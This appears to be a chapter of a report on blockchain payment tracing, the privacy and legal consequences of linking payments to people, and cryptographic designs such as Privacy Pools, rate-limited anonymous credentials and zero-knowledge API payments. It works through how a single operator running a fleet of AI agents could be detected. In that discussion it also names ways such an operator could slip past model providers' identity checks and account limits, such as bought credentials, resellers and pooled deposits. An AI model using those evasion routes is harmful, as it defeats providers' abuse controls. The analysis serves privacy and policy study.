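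In *When the cookie meets the blockchain*, Goldfeder, Kalodner and colleagues (2017) showed how advertising and analytics companies could connect blockchain payments to people. Many web shops include these companies' tracking code, which recognises a visitor's browser by a cookie. A company that learns the approximate price and time of a purchase can search the ledger for a matching payment. Of 130 merchants that accepted Bitcoin, at least 53 sent payment details to outside companies. With realistic uncertainty about price and time, a company could match over 60% of payments to a single transaction and narrow the vast majority to five or fewer candidates.

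A tracker can often identify a customer's wallet even if the customer mixes their coins before paying. After a CoinJoin, a coin could have come from any participant's wallet. But if a tracker knows that one person made two purchases with mixed coins, it can look for a wallet that is a candidate for both. In simulations where the customer mixed coins three times and the tracker saw two payments, this method found the right wallet 98% of the time. The researchers also made real purchases with mixed coins. For 25 pairs of these purchases, one tracker received data about both, and it could have identified the wallet for 20 of the pairs.

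That test involved only 11 purchases with mixed coins, and shops have probably changed their websites since 2017. However, trackers can apply the method to old logs, so earlier purchases may still expose a customer who blocks trackers today.

### Why an agent's purchases may reveal more

Someone who subscribes to a data service leaves a record of one charge a month, whatever they look up. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents that instead pay for each query, slice of data or model call. In one example, an agent that monitors a firm's risks buys a price feed when an asset the firm holds as collateral becomes volatile. A rival who recognised the agent's address could learn what the firm was worried about before the firm traded.

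Private plans can leak in the same way. Suppose a person's agent pays for a list of divorce lawyers, a house valuation and a search for one-bedroom flats, all within an hour. With x402, the ledger shows the payer, seller, amount and time of each purchase. If the sellers' addresses are publicly known and their prices differ by product, a stranger who knows whose agent it is could guess the plan. The agent's payments reveal the research, which may happen months before a lawyer's bill appears on a card statement and before the person has decided anything.

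Gong also wants regulated firms to keep more information about each payment, including the agent's mandate, its budget, the seller's quote and proof of delivery. These records wouldn't have to be public, but auditors and supervisors could see them. They would make it easier to tell who authorised a payment, but would also give a thief or a nosy employee a much fuller account of what the firm was doing.

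### Costs to people outside the fleet

Some of the harm comes from how long the records last. Unlike old cloud bills, which the host can delete, a blockchain payment can't be deleted from every copy of the chain. An address that nobody can connect to its owner today may become traceable in ten years, if an exchange leaks its customer list or someone invents a better clustering method. The owner's whole payment history would then be exposed at once.

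Joining the records of shops, cloud hosts and model providers would make one controller's fleet of agents much easier to find, but anyone with access to the joined database could also track every honest customer.

People wrongly placed in a cluster may have nobody to complain to. Suppose an exchange refuses a freelancer's deposit because a tracing company has mistakenly linked her client's address to a fleet of agents. The exchange may not tell her why, and she isn't the tracing company's customer. The company can correct the label because it is stored in the company's own database, not on the blockchain, but the correction also has to reach everyone who bought the label.

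Identity checks create collections of documents that criminals want. In May 2025, Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff abroad to copy the records of nearly 70,000 customers. The stolen data included home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom. Customers can't change their date of birth the way they can change a stolen password, and thieves can use addresses and account balances to choose whom to rob.

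Some people can't pass identity checks. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others, such as a journalist whose government could demand the records, have papers but can't safely use them. An identity check raises costs for someone running many agents, but it may shut these people out.

### US law on records that companies hold

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, gave Miller no protected interest in his bank records. After officials found an illegal distillery in a warehouse rented to him, Treasury agents used subpoenas, which don't need a judge's advance approval as search warrants do, to get copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements from two banks. The banks didn't tell him. The court reasoned that the records belonged to the banks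 and that Miller had taken the risk that they would pass on what he told them. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

Congress responded with a law in 1978. According to *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a guide by the US privacy group EPIC, federal agencies generally have to notify customers and let them object before a bank or similar institution hands over their records. The law doesn't restrict state police, and it probably doesn't cover billing records held by a model provider or cloud host.

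In *United States v. Richard Gratkowski* (2020), the Fifth Circuit applied the third-party doctrine to the clustering of Bitcoin addresses. Federal agents used an outside service to find a cluster of addresses belonging to a child pornography website, then subpoenaed Coinbase for information on every customer who had paid any address in the cluster. The court held that Gratkowski, one of those customers, had no privacy interest in the public ledger or in Coinbase's records. The court compared both to bank records, and noted that sending bitcoin takes a deliberate act and isn't a pervasive part of daily life.

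Such a subpoena also exposes anyone who paid an address that the clustering software added by mistake. The court's reasons may apply less well to agents' payments. If an agent makes hundreds of small payments a day without asking its owner, the owner hasn't deliberately made each one. If most people have such agents, the payments will also be part of daily life. A court might still say that the owner chose to use the agent.

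In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had obtained location records from Google for phones near the scene. The court ruled that this was a search, even though Google held the records and they covered only about two hours. It considered phone locations much more revealing than bank records, and compared a user's location history to emails, documents and calendars, which people reasonably see as their own even when Google stores them.

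*The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case, says *Miller* is still good law but covers less than it used to. Justice Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to Amazon purchase histories and Venmo payment logs, which he thinks the third-party doctrine clearly covers.

Under the majority's reasoning, an agent's prompts look more like private documents, while a monthly bill looks more like a bank record. A bill that lists every query is somewhere in between. Investigators can expect to get ledger data and ordinary bills without a warrant, but they can't safely assume the same about prompts. None of this restricts private tracing companies, because the Fourth Amendment applies only to the government.

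### European law on blockchain records

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to companies and most public bodies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce it, published a first version of its blockchain guidance in April 2025 and the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), in July 2026.

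Under the guidelines, a blockchain address is personal data if someone can associate it with an identifiable person. Whether an address meets that test may depend on who holds it. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that under the board's draft guidance on anonymisation, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. A customer's address is clearly personal data for an exchange that has the customer's passport, but it may not be for a shop that has only the address. If an analyst puts the address in a cluster with a known name, all the addresses in the cluster probably become personal data for the analyst.

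The EDPB advises organisations to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain, and says they can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. If someone is entitled to have their data erased, the organisation can delete the separate records that connect them to the blockchain entry. But anyone else who has already recorded that connection, such as a tracing company, can still identify the person. The tracing company has its own duties under the GDPR.

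The guidelines also say that organisations should prevent anyone from linking a person's earlier transactions to later ones if the links could identify that person. Clustering depends on such links, so transactions on a system that fully followed this advice would be very hard to trace. The guidelines are written for organisations that use blockchains, and they don't say that tracing is unlawful. They allow governments to restrict people's data rights for purposes such as fighting money laundering, if the restrictions are necessary, proportionate and strictly defined in law. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports, for example, that crypto companies must keep identity and transaction records for at least five years after a customer leaves.

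European law may help people whose accounts are placed in the wrong cluster. If the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover a decision made by a smart contract, the person affected must be able to get human intervention and contest the decision, regardless of what the blockchain records. A registry that automatically ignored ratings from every account in a flagged cluster might have to offer these safeguards.

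### The argument over wide tracing

Supporters of wide record-keeping point out that nobody knows in advance whose records an investigation will need. Congress said it required US banks to keep records because they are useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. Gong makes a related argument about agents. A firm remains legally responsible for its agents, but the model, wallet and tools may come from different companies. Unless somebody keeps records that connect these parts, nobody may be able to work out why an agent made a payment or who authorised it.

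Opponents object to the same ability to look back at everyone. The majority in *Chatrie* called the government's access to phone locations a "virtual panopticon". The court wasn't reassured that police had asked for only two hours of data, because police can choose the two hours afterwards. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people have no business relationship with the trackers that could identify them, and many don't know the trackers exist. They also acknowledge that their methods could help the police.

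Gong's argument is convincing for a regulated firm, which chooses to use agents and can keep its own records of them. It is a much weaker reason to pool records about private individuals. The fleet's operator could keep much of its activity out of a pooled database by using resellers or a downloaded model, while most honest customers would still be recorded.

### Proving one fact without showing the record

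Several designs would let people prove something useful to a website or investigator while keeping the rest of their records private:

| Design | What stays hidden | What an investigator can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pools | Which deposit paid for a withdrawal | That the money didn't come from certain listed deposits |
| Anonymous credentials with a limit | The user's name, and their activity on other sites | Whether two accounts on one site used the same credential |
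| Zero-knowledge payment for API calls | Which customer paid for a request | The text, time and IP address of the request, and who made deposits |
| Identity in escrow | The user's name, until a court orders its release | The verified name behind one credential |
| Match-only search | Records that don't match | Which entries appear in both sets of records |

### Privacy Pools

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and four co-authors proposed Privacy Pools in 2023. The design adds a check to a mixer like Tornado Cash. Someone who reviews deposits publishes a list of acceptable ones, leaving out any that appear to come from thefts. To withdraw, a user must supply a zero-knowledge proof that the money came from a deposit on the list, without revealing which one.

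Suppose a pool holds 1,000 equal deposits, and the reviewer leaves 50 stolen ones off the approved list. Each honest user can still hide among 950 deposits, a loss of less than 0.1 bits of anonymity, but the thief can't prove that a withdrawal came from an approved deposit. This tradeoff is good for honest users if the reviewer is fair and quick. If a theft is discovered after the withdrawal, changing the list can't stop it, and a clustering error could exclude an innocent person's deposit.

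The design does almost nothing to reveal that one person controls the fleet, because its proofs concern where the money came from. If the operator's money comes from a salary, all 200 agents can receive withdrawals with valid proofs.

### Anonymous credentials with a limit

A site can limit each person to one account without learning anyone's name. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The applicant's software creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. When the person joins a site, the software computes a tag from the secret and the site's name, and proves that the tag comes from a signed secret. The site allows one account per tag. A credential always produces the same tag on that site but a different one elsewhere, so two sites can't use the tags to compare their users.

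If two of the fleet's agents try to join with the same credential, the site will detect it immediately. The site doesn't need to check cards or IP addresses, so it won't mistakenly group strangers who share a network.

A similar method can limit the number of messages. Each credential comes with, say, 50 numbered tickets a day, and each ticket defines a straight line:

y = s + ax

Here, s is the user's secret and x is a hash of the message. The software calculates the slope a from s, the date and the ticket number. With each message, it reveals x and y and proves that it calculated them correctly. One point doesn't determine a line, so it doesn't reveal s. If the user uses the same ticket for two different messages, the two points determine the line and reveal s.

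For example, let s = 7 and a = 3. A message with x = 2 gives y = 13, and another with x = 5 gives y = 22. The site can calculate the slope as (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3 and the secret as 13 − 3 × 2 = 7, then block that credential. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes guessing the secret impractical. A user can send 50 messages that the site can't link to each other, but a 51st would require reusing a ticket.

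Suppose the fleet's eighty social media agents each post 25 times a day, for a total of 2,000 posts. With a daily limit of 50 posts per person, the operator would need 40 credentials. If the site also allowed only one account per person, the operator would need 80. These limits would cap the fleet without identifying anyone, but only if the operator can't buy or borrow credentials. At an invented price of $10 each, 80 credentials would cost $800. Resellers of Claude already recruit people to complete identity checks, so a market in credentials seems likely.

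Issuers could discourage people from lending credentials by making the same secret control something valuable, such as the owner's bank account, but a lost or stolen secret would then do more harm. Companies with many legitimate agents would need a higher limit, which an operator might try to get through a shell company. Issuers would also still have to check documents or biometrics to avoid giving one person two credentials, so the risks of theft and exclusion remain.

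### Paying for API calls without an account

The straight-line method can also stop customers from spending the same prepaid credit twice, which would let a model provider sell access without keeping accounts:

1. A customer deposits $100 in a smart contract, along with a hash of a secret.
2. The deposit covers 2,000 numbered requests at up to 5 cents each.
3. With each request, the customer's software proves that it knows the secret behind one of the deposits and that the request number is between 1 and 2,000. It also reveals one point on that number's line.
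4. The provider answers the request. If the customer uses a number twice, the two points reveal the secret, and the provider can claim the deposit.

Someone could then ask a model about an illness without the question being recorded on an account in their name. The fleet's operator would also benefit, because all 200 agents could draw on the same deposits without a shared bill or card for the provider to find. If an authority planted a marker, the provider might find a request that contained it but could not identify the customer or suspend an account.

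Some evidence would remain. The agents might still send the same long instructions or connect from the same servers. At 100 requests a day each, they would also use up ten $100 deposits a day, and an analyst might link those deposits by where the money came from. The provider could also ask for an anonymous credential with each request. That would restore a limit per person, though a controller could again get around it with bought credentials.

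### Identity in escrow

A site may want to be able to identify an agent's controller if the agent causes serious harm. An issuer could verify the controller's name and encrypt it so that only a group of trustees can read it. Each trustee would hold part of the decryption key, and any three of five, for example, could decrypt the name together. The agent would show each site the encrypted name, with a proof that the issuer had verified it. The agent's software could change the encryption each time so that sites couldn't use the encrypted name to track the agent. If a court ordered the name revealed, three trustees would decrypt the copy that one site had recorded.

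If the shop persuaded a court to release the names behind ten suspicious reviewers and all ten names matched, it would have strong evidence that the reviewers had one owner. Ten different names might mean ten independent customers, or ten people the operator had paid. Each release reveals only one name, so honest customers lose little privacy when the system works as intended.

If three of the trustees are in one country, its government could force them to identify a dissident. Spreading the trustees across several countries would make this harder, but it would also slow legitimate requests. A break-in at the issuer could expose the original documents, as happened at Coinbase.

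### Searches that return only a match

Two companies can find out whether they have a customer in common without showing each other their customer lists. Suppose two model providers want to compare the phone numbers on suspicious accounts. Each turns its numbers into hashes and scrambles them with its own secret key. They exchange the scrambled lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key. If h is the hash of a phone number and the companies' keys are a and b, the result is the same in either order:

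(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

A phone number on both lists therefore becomes the same value, while the others remain unreadable. As with card numbers, hashes made without a secret key wouldn't be safe, because a computer could try every possible number. The EDPB warns against relying on such hashes when putting data on a public blockchain.

This could link a fleet that used the same phone numbers at both companies, but not one that used new details for every account. A company could cheat by adding guessed phone numbers to its list to learn which ones belong to the other's customers, so the companies would need to limit how many entries each list contains and check where they came from.

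A provider could run a similarly limited search for the police, such as one for a planted marker, and report only the matching sessions, but it would still be searching the records of many innocent customers. In the *Chatrie* investigation, Google's first response covered 19 devices and contained no names. According to WilmerHale, the police then wanted more data on all 19 and settled for nine only because Google insisted, and Google eventually identified three people. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the search unreasonable, partly because officers could demand more data without going back to a judge. A match-only search would protect people better if police needed a judge's further approval to learn who was behind a match.
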